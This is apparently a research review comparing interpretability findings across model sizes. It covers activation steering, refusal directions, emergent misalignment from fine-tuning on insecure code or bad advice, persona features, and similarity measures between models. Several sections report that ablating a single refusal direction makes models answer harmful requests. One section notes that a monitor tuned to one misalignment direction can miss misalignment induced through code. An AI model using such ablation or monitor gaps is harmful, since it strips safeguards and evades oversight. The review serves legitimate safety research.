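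Commenters on the post objected that the experiment used the simplest kind of steering. Larger models may represent facts in more complicated shapes, so moving activations in a straight line could produce ones unlike any the model normally has. Better vectors, or vectors at more layers, might restore the effect. One commenter reported no clear barrier in models up to Gemma 3 12B with a method that uses the structure of the model's weights to steer it. Another suggested that Google might have changed its open models in a way that blocks simple steering. The author thought deliberate interference was unlikely, and agreed that specific false facts are probably an unusually hard target.

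The best reply is that relying on better methods would require safety teams to keep finding new steering techniques as models improved, instead of using a proven one. That is a reasonable concern about planning, but the evidence that steering is approaching a limit is weak. The Gemma test used only a few questions, over 96% of steered replies in Llama 3.3 70B did not recover, and Wu and colleagues still found substantial effects at 70 and 72 billion parameters. None of these experiments includes a frontier-scale model.

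### Which explanation fits

Unequal strengths could explain the results in Llama 2 and OLMo 2, because neither team scaled its vectors to the length of the activations. They cannot explain the Gemma 3 result, where the author raised the strength until the model broke down. In Qwen3, Wu and colleagues found that the false trend appeared only when they combined raw strengths with a fixed layer and a measure based on the first token of the target word.

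Ali and colleagues suggest instead that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it, but their own results fit this explanation poorly. The three Llama 2 models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, and steering worked best about 40% of the way through, which leaves roughly 19, 24 and 48 layers after the vector is added. Nearly all of the decline occurs between the smallest and middle models, which differ by only five remaining layers, and almost none occurs over the next 24. Armstrong and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B and 70B needed the same relative strength before they refused half of all harmless requests.

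*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. There was no evidence that the early push quickly produced a change that lasted without the vector. Later layers that erased the vector, as self-repair might, would therefore weaken steering. Whether larger models erase more of it is untested.

The preferred explanation in the Gemma study is that larger models anchor facts better. A larger model may recall that a caracara is a falcon through many layers at once, so one vector cannot override them all. Billa's results count somewhat against this. Billa also steered models towards wrong answers, for example by adding a "Europe" vector to prompts about places in Asia, and the effect was no smaller in larger Pythia models. In a separate demonstration, a steered Gemma 2 2B completed "The capital of England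 is" with "Paris". But the Pythia models are weak by current standards, and a fact they barely know may be easy to override.

Steerability differs widely between behaviours, but these differences do not clearly explain why results vary across the size sweeps. Refusal became harder to steer with size in Llama 2 but not in Llama 3.1. Bas and Novak compared traits and public figures in only one model, so their results cannot show whether model size affects the two differently.

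Steering can seem to fail because it was applied at the wrong layer. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa found that steering at the middle layer had almost no effect on five kinds of factual and word-completion prompts, while steering near the end worked. But refusal in Llama 3.2 1B could be steered from the middle onwards. A layer where a probe is accurate is not necessarily one where steering works. In Gemma 2 2B, a logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. However, Ali and colleagues tried every layer, so a badly chosen layer cannot explain the decline they found.

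To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run one experiment on many sizes of a single family, changing one factor at a time:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal strength | Set each push as a fraction of activation length and try the full range | The trend with size disappears |
| More layers after the push | After each later layer, restore the part of the activation along the vector | Large models respond like small ones |
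| Better-anchored facts | Compare facts that the models know with equal confidence | Size no longer matters at equal confidence |
| Type of behaviour | Steer facts, refusal and personality traits in the same models | Only some behaviours become harder to steer |
| Choice of layer | Try every layer and choose the best on separate examples | The trend disappears without any change in strength |

Qwen3.5 would be a suitable model family because its models range from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. The researchers should record changes in log-odds as well as probabilities, so that a confident model does not look resistant just because probabilities near 0 or 1 change little. They should also compare models at equal fluency. Otherwise, a larger model could appear easier to steer only because it stays coherent under stronger steering.

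## Refusal and misalignment directions across sizes

Researchers have steered refusal in a wider range of models than most other behaviours. They have also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful, in models ranging from very small to very large. In both cases, closer testing complicated an early claim about a single direction, though model size is only part of the reason.

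### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions at many layers and token positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal without disturbing other behaviour. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for the health benefits of yoga by saying the information could be dangerous.

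Removing the refusal direction was about as effective in large Qwen models as in small ones. With it removed, the models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 79%, 84% and 78% of a standard set of requests. In Llama 2, the shares at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters were 23%, 7% and 4% with the default system prompt, and 80%, 61% and 63% without it. Most of the drop occurred between the two smaller models, as it did when Ali and colleagues added refusal vectors to Llama 2.

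One direction was therefore enough to control refusal in models of up to 72 billion parameters, in at least some model families. But the researchers kept only the best candidate for each model, so other directions might also have worked.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A refusal direction had to meet two conditions: adding more of it makes refusal more likely, and removing it stops the model refusing harmful requests but leaves its replies to harmless ones unchanged. They found sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N whose positive combinations also work:

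r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

These combinations form a cone. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the corner of a box extended without limit. To test each cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and removed them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model.

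Larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, a cone's weakest directions became less effective as it gained dimensions, and this happened faster in the smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have wider residual streams, with 5,120 numbers in the 14B model compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model. The trend fits the prediction that behaviours take up more dimensions as models grow, but it comes from one family and was not tested above 14B.

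A toy model shows how one direction can be enough to control refusal even though several such directions exist. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the model refuses whenever the sum of the coordinates exceeds 4. A harmful request is at (3, 3) and a harmless one at (0, 0). Removing the first coordinate of the harmful request leaves (0, 3), whose sum is 3, so the model answers. Removing the second coordinate also works, as does removing the diagonal direction, which leaves (0, 0). Adding 5 along either axis, or along any direction between them, makes the model refuse the harmless request. The refusal directions fill a two-dimensional cone, even though the later layers compute only the sum.

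A cone therefore does not prove that refusal has several mechanisms. Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent either, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one could weaken another in later layers. They devised a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, which suggests that they capture different parts of refusal.

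### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 refusal categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety categories resembled one another more than they resembled categories such as incomplete questions.

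Steering with these directions had much more similar effects. At the steering strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts, but the wording of the refusals differed. The direction from prompts that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

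Some of this similarity is inevitable, because any two directions look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. The directions differed more in the other two models. At strengths where every other direction caused at least 85% refusal, the direction for incomplete requests caused 65% to 70% in Llama 3 8B and about 50% in Qwen 7B. Still, Joad and colleagues report that all the directions raised correct and mistaken refusals together at weaker strengths too.

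They explain the similarity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. The 11 categories share a core of refusal features, and each adds some of its own. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, and all of their overlap comes from an equal share of this core, each has a component of √0.5, or about 0.71, along the core. Steering with either one pushes the core at 71% of full strength, so a somewhat stronger push compensates. This explanation is harder to apply to the nearly perpendicular pairs.

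Removing a direction revealed more of the differences. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Adding a direction can therefore be enough to cause a behaviour even if removing that direction doesn't eliminate it. The toy model behaves this way if it refuses whenever *either* coordinate exceeds 2. Adding 3 along one axis causes refusal, but a prompt at (3, 3) is still refused after one coordinate is removed.

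Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where they think more redundant circuitry might separate the directions. Much smaller models show signs of redundancy. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that a single direction largely accounted for refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, regardless of the method used to find the direction.

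Size alone cannot explain that change, because one direction still worked well in Qwen2.5 7B, which is almost as large as Qwen3 8B, and in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2023. The Qwen3 models are newer and write out their reasoning, so their training may have spread refusal over more directions. Steering towards refusal has been more robust. Armstrong and colleagues could still do it with one direction in Qwen2.5-72B, and could transfer refusal directions from one model to another.

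### Emergent misalignment at different sizes

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance.

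Turner and colleagues soon reproduced the effect in far smaller models, training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations instead of code. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave 40% misaligned replies while remaining 99% coherent.

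Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the same three kinds of advice on a 3-billion-parameter model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four larger models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Their rates are similar:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training data | Misaligned replies | Source |
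|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | Medical, financial, sports | 27%, 35%, 27% | Haseeb and Tahir |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | Medical, legal, security | 21%, 21%, 27% | Vetter and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | Medical, legal, security | 23%, 24%, 27% | Vetter and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | Medical, legal, security | 28%, 17%, 19% | Vetter and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | Medical, legal, security | 35%, 25%, 27% | Vetter and colleagues |

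The two teams used different questions, judges and coherence standards, so small differences between their results mean little. But there is no sign that training on bad advice stops causing misalignment in small models.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained two copies each of GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. They had both copies complete neutral sentences and scored the results from 0 to 10 for alignment. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

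Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned than their secure copies in both training runs. The correlation between model size and the gap in alignment was 0.67. After training on bad medical advice, all 12 models tested became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

The trend for code depends mostly on the few models above 200 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes a model, may also affect the trend. Schreiber and Goldstein chose it separately for each model, and cutting GPT-4o's to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of its misalignment. Dickson and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, found the opposite tendency among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but it was not statistically significant. *Not All Misalignment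 Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used the same training settings for eight open models and 13 datasets, and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways, so a trend in a single score may not apply to every kind of misbehaviour.

Emergent misalignment therefore appeared in models from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, but whether it grows with size is less certain. The original experiment, training on insecure code, has a weaker effect in small models. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version. A researcher who had tried only insecure code on a model of this size could easily have concluded that emergent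 misalignment did not occur.

### A direction shared across fine-tunes

If different kinds of bad advice have the same broad effect, they may also cause the same internal change. Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after studying Qwen2.5-14B. They computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations of each misaligned fine-tune, and the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Nadaf found a cosine of 0.90 for fine-tunes of the same model, compared with 0.11 for a control.

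Nadaf also found a related structure in the model before any harmful training. The model read the same reply after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so any difference in activations had to come from the description. For each of four topics, including code, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space and random sets score 0.0008.

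Removing the shared structure throughout training on bad advice lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning from the harmful examples in general.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how general the shared direction is, using two models with 32 billion parameters:

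| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

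For conversational data, the shared direction held from 14 to 32 billion parameters. It weakened or disappeared when the format changed to code, even with the same content. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the direction found in the insecure-code version increased misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) isolated a representation of general misalignment partly so that developers could monitor it, but a monitor that watches for the direction found with bad advice could miss a model that became misaligned through code.

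These results seem to conflict with Nadaf's, in which code shared a structure with the other topics. But Nadaf measured how a model represents a reckless speaker, while Li and colleagues measured what training changed. Training on code may also teach a model to answer in code, which would make the code direction differ from the others. Nobody has used both measures on the same models.

### Persona features

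Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause inside GPT-4o. They ranked the features by how much their activation increased after harmful training, then steered with the top 1,000 to see which affected behaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering the misaligned models away from it reduced misalignment. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the behavioural tests detected no misalignment.

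Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so training on it strengthens that character, and the model then behaves badly on every topic.

Vetter and colleagues found similar changes in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one jailbreak-persona feature made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Gemma 2 9B had three features with effects above 30%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had fewer effective features. The 9B model is barely larger than those two, so the difference probably comes more from the model family or the autoencoders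 than from size.

The persona finding started in a large closed model and held in small open ones, but its interpretation is contested. Li and colleagues found that a misaligned model behaves worst on prompts that resemble its training data. They measured resemblance by distance in the original model's activations, and the rank correlation between distance and harmful behaviour averaged −0.73. When they instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, distance made no difference. Harmful training therefore does not simply switch a model into an evil character that behaves the same way everywhere, though it could still strengthen such a character more in some contexts than in others.

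### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether their three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one for each kind of advice, also share the components that produce the direction. For each of 368 attention heads, they copied the head's output from a misaligned version into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction.

Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Three randomly chosen top fives would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. The rankings were not fully independent, though, because the three versions started from the same model and the researchers defined all three directions with replies written by the medical version.

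The heads also affected behaviour. When the researchers replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's, misalignment fell:

| Training data | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Another test swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between versions. The swapped-in outputs had 59% to 119% of the original outputs' effect on the model's preference for misaligned replies, so the heads seem to function similarly in each version.

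Both tests used only nine prompts. The remaining misalignment must come from other parts of the network. All three versions were trained on advice, the format in which fine-tuned models share a direction even at 32 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the same heads matter after training on code. It is also unknown whether larger models concentrate misalignment in so few heads, because the experiment has not gone beyond 3 billion parameters.

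## Measuring whether two models represent things alike

The experiments so far followed one behaviour at a time from model to model. Researchers can also compare two models as a whole by running them on the same inputs and calculating a single score for how similar their activations are. If a small model and a large one organise inputs in nearly the same way, a finding about one is more likely to have a counterpart in the other. But some scores rise with the models' width and depth even when the models have nothing in common, which makes them easy to misread.

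### Five measures of similarity

Suppose researchers run two models on the same n inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. A given row represents the same input in both tables, but the columns don't correspond, and one table may have more columns than the other.

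Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether pairs of inputs with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the directions in which activations vary most have the greatest influence on it.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each model such that the projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations:

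CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r

Here a direction with little variance counts as much as a dominant one.

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one table to fit the other as closely as possible. It requires tables of equal width:

distance = the smallest possible ‖X − YQ‖, where Q is a rotation or reflection

Dividing the distance by ‖Y‖ and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a similarity score.

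Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses the distances between inputs. Researchers list the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, D_X(i, j) and D_Y(i, j), and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists:

RSA = rank correlation of D_X(i, j) with D_Y(i, j), over all pairs i < j

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses only the k inputs closest to each input. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the neighbours of input i in the two models, the score is the average share that they have in common:

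mKNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The toy model from the start of the report shows how much the results of these measures can differ. Its two harmless requests were at (0, 1) and (2, 1), and its two harmful ones were at (3, 5) and (5, 5). Suppose a second model is the same except that each first coordinate is ten times as large.

| Measure | Changes that do not affect it | Score for the stretched copy |
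|---|---|---|
| CKA | Rotation, overall size | 0.91 |
| CCA | Any reversible linear change | 1.00 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, reflection | 0.14 (0.62 if both tables are first scaled to the same size) |
| RSA | Anything that keeps the order of distances | 0.82 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | Anything that keeps the same nearest neighbours | 0.50 |

A rotated copy would score 1 on all five measures. In the stretched copy, one harmless request has a harmful request as its nearest neighbour, so mKNN drops to 0.5. A linear probe along the second coordinate still separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both models.

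### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the recent interest in these measures comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, or from images instead of text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and captions are the shadows here, produced by a world that the models have in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued, among other things, that few representations can serve many tasks at once, so models that do more tasks have fewer options, and that a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best representation.

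They first compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

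If the hypothesis is true, it would support applying findings from one capable model to another, but it gives less support for using small models as proxies for large ones. Among the 78 vision models, the weak ones differed from one another as well as from the strong ones, so a tiny model's representations could be far from whatever the large models are converging on.

### How width and depth inflate scores

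Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of such a trend can appear between models with no relationship at all. Suppose that both tables contain pure noise, with n inputs, width d and a variance of 1 in every column. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is then a sum of random products. Its square averages n − 1, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about d²(n − 1). XᵀX has similar random entries, but it also has d diagonal entries of about n − 1 each, so ‖XᵀX‖² is about d(n − 1)² + d²(n − 1). The same holds for YᵀY. Therefore

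CKA ≈ d²(n − 1) / [d(n − 1)² + d²(n − 1)] = d / (d + n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level of CKA is 0.43 for models of width 768 and 0.89 for models of width 8,192. It rises with width because random points in a very wide space are all nearly perpendicular and about equally far apart. Two unrelated sets of random points therefore have similar geometry, which CKA scores as agreement. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours.

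| Width of both models | CKA of noise, 1,024 inputs | CKA of noise, 16,000 inputs | mKNN of noise, k = 10, 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Noise is close to the worst case, because real activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models' inputs are randomly re-paired, their average CKA is exactly √(P_X P_Y)/(n − 1), where P is a layer's effective number of directions and n is the number of inputs. If P is 50 in both layers, this chance level is 0.05 with 1,024 inputs, however wide the models are. In practice, though, wider models tend to have higher chance levels. In two families of vision models, Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a pair's combined width and the size of the correction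 it needed.

Comparing deeper models also makes a high score by chance more likely. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of one model matches which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. The highest of 100 independent random scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

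### Correcting by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring what the same procedure gives when the inputs do not match:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one. Use the same shuffle for every layer, recalculate all the scores and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times.
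4. Put the real result and the shuffled ones in order, and find the threshold τ that only the top 5% exceed.
5. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if it is below the threshold.

A perfect match still scores 1 after this correction, and a match no better than chance scores 0. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the apparent increase with size becomes a decrease.

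They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
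| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs remained more alike than chance by both CKA and mKNN, but the tendency of CKA to rise with capability mostly disappeared. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

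Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the correction itself may have removed a real trend in CKA. The highest real score and the highest shuffled score can come from different layers, because shuffled scores are highest where the effective number of directions is largest. If that number grows quickly with model size, so does the threshold, even if the threshold has little to do with the best-matching layers. The correction changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When Shi, Han and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested.

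Whether models converge in overall layout therefore remains an open question, and the evidence that they converge in neighbourhoods is also weaker than it looks. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values before comparing models. Without clipping, the trends at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ family reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. The comparison also includes only three sizes of LLaMA-1, too few to establish a trend.

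### Coarse categories or fine detail

A nearest neighbour among 1,024 items may not be very similar to the original item. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so their choices no longer match, though both are sensible.

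When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of the k = 10 nearest neighbours that the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, but identical representations would share every neighbour at any collection size. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items.

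Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues think the local agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is really agreement about coarse categories. On a set of labelled photographs, vision and language models agreed best, with an RSA of 0.75, when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions of variation. RSA fell to 0.55 as they restored the finer detail. Longer captions raised agreement, but only up to about 250 words.

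Shi, Han and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the test becoming stricter, since a fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller region in a larger collection. That is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' reading that the models share broad categories and the original test was too coarse to detect much else.

The rise in similarity to vision models as language models get stronger also levels off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including many newer ones, and measured strength with tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to the vision model DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by text prediction or everyday common sense. The levelling off remained when they used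 a stronger vision model, but they did not scale up the language and vision models together.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global agreement mixes up two things, because mKNN differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. Like mKNN, this score generally rose with model capability after correction.

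You et al. then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 10% disagreement cuts the credit by about 60%, local agreement kept 39% of its original value and global agreement kept 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%. The trend with capability also flattened. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

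The claim about global structure is the weaker part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links. The new measure therefore mostly reflects nearest-neighbour overlap.

### Comparing small and large language models

Two language models receive the same text and often learned from similar data, so they are much easier to match with each other than with a vision model, and their corrected scores are higher. Low agreement between images and captions is therefore little evidence against using small language models as proxies for larger ones.

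*Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) compares Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Across matching layers, CKA averaged 0.898 both with and without a correction for the bias from width. For untrained copies of the models, the corrected score was 0.057. A linear map from the larger model's activations also predicted 84% of the variance in the smaller model's on text not used to fit the map. But most of the middle layers scored close to 1 with one another, so CKA could not identify which layers of the two models corresponded.

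Koepke and colleagues included a similar control, comparing OpenLLaMA 3B with OpenLLaMA 13B. The two models had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of captions, and this share stayed stable as the collection grew to a million items. Chance agreement at that size is one in a million, so correcting for it would barely change the result. These two language models therefore largely share the fine detail that vision and language models do not.

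Both pairs come from a single family and share a training recipe, and the larger model in each is only three to four times the size of the smaller. Kimi K3 is 2,000 times as large as the bigger Pythia model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares only models from different families, because shared training data and recipes could produce the similarity. Its similarity scores ranked in the same order across depths and model sizes under both bias-corrected CKA and chance-adjusted mKNN. The choice of measure may therefore matter less when comparing two language models than when comparing a language model with a vision model.

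A broader comparison found more disagreement. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) applied RSA to 16 language models, from GPT-2 variants to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. RSA scores are close to zero for unrelated models at any width, so they do not need the correction that CKA needs. On ordinary web text, the average score was about 0.53. For only those pairs of texts in which at least one was among the other's nearest 0.5% in either model, the average was about 0.10.

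Some of that drop is unavoidable, because close neighbours have similar distances and small disagreements are enough to change their order. Wu and Khosla also tested groups of sentences with something in common, and agreement mostly held up. It was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning, compared with 0.48 among unrelated sentences, but only 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form. Language models therefore seem to share many fine distinctions, but not all.

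Published similarity scores between language models still need checking for bias, because many are calculated from few inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines methods for detecting whether one model was copied from another, and notes that one method calculates CKA from 200 prompts. With that many inputs and a width of 4,096, the formula above gives a score of 0.95 for pure noise. Bias-corrected CKA largely removes the problem.

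### Why a high score does not guarantee transfer

Even a correctly measured score says little about one particular direction. Suppose that two models have the same strong direction for a text's topic, with a standard deviation of 10. The first model also has a direction for lying, with a standard deviation of 1. In the second model, the corresponding direction varies just as much but has nothing to do with lying. Given plenty of inputs, their similarity is

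CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999

A lie probe could work perfectly in the first model even if no linear probe for lies could work in the second. CCA would give 0.5, which shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it. Real comparisons can be almost as lopsided, as in Koepke and colleagues' photograph experiment, where three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA.

The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. A lie and an honest answer to the same question may differ by only a word or two, so their activations may be close together. Wu and Khosla found the least agreement between models at such small distances. Ordinary web text also contains few examples of a model deceiving its user or refusing a request. Armstrong and colleagues' map for refusal directions had the same weakness until they added a few harmful and harmless prompts to the ordinary questions.

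Steering also depends on what the later layers do. Two models could have identical activations at layer 20 and score 1 on every measure, but only one might use a given direction to decide whether to refuse. A steering vector can also push activations to places that no ordinary input reaches, which a comparison based on ordinary inputs does not cover. Finally, a model whose activations are a rotated copy of another's scores 1 on every measure, but a steering vector from the original would need a learned map to work in it.

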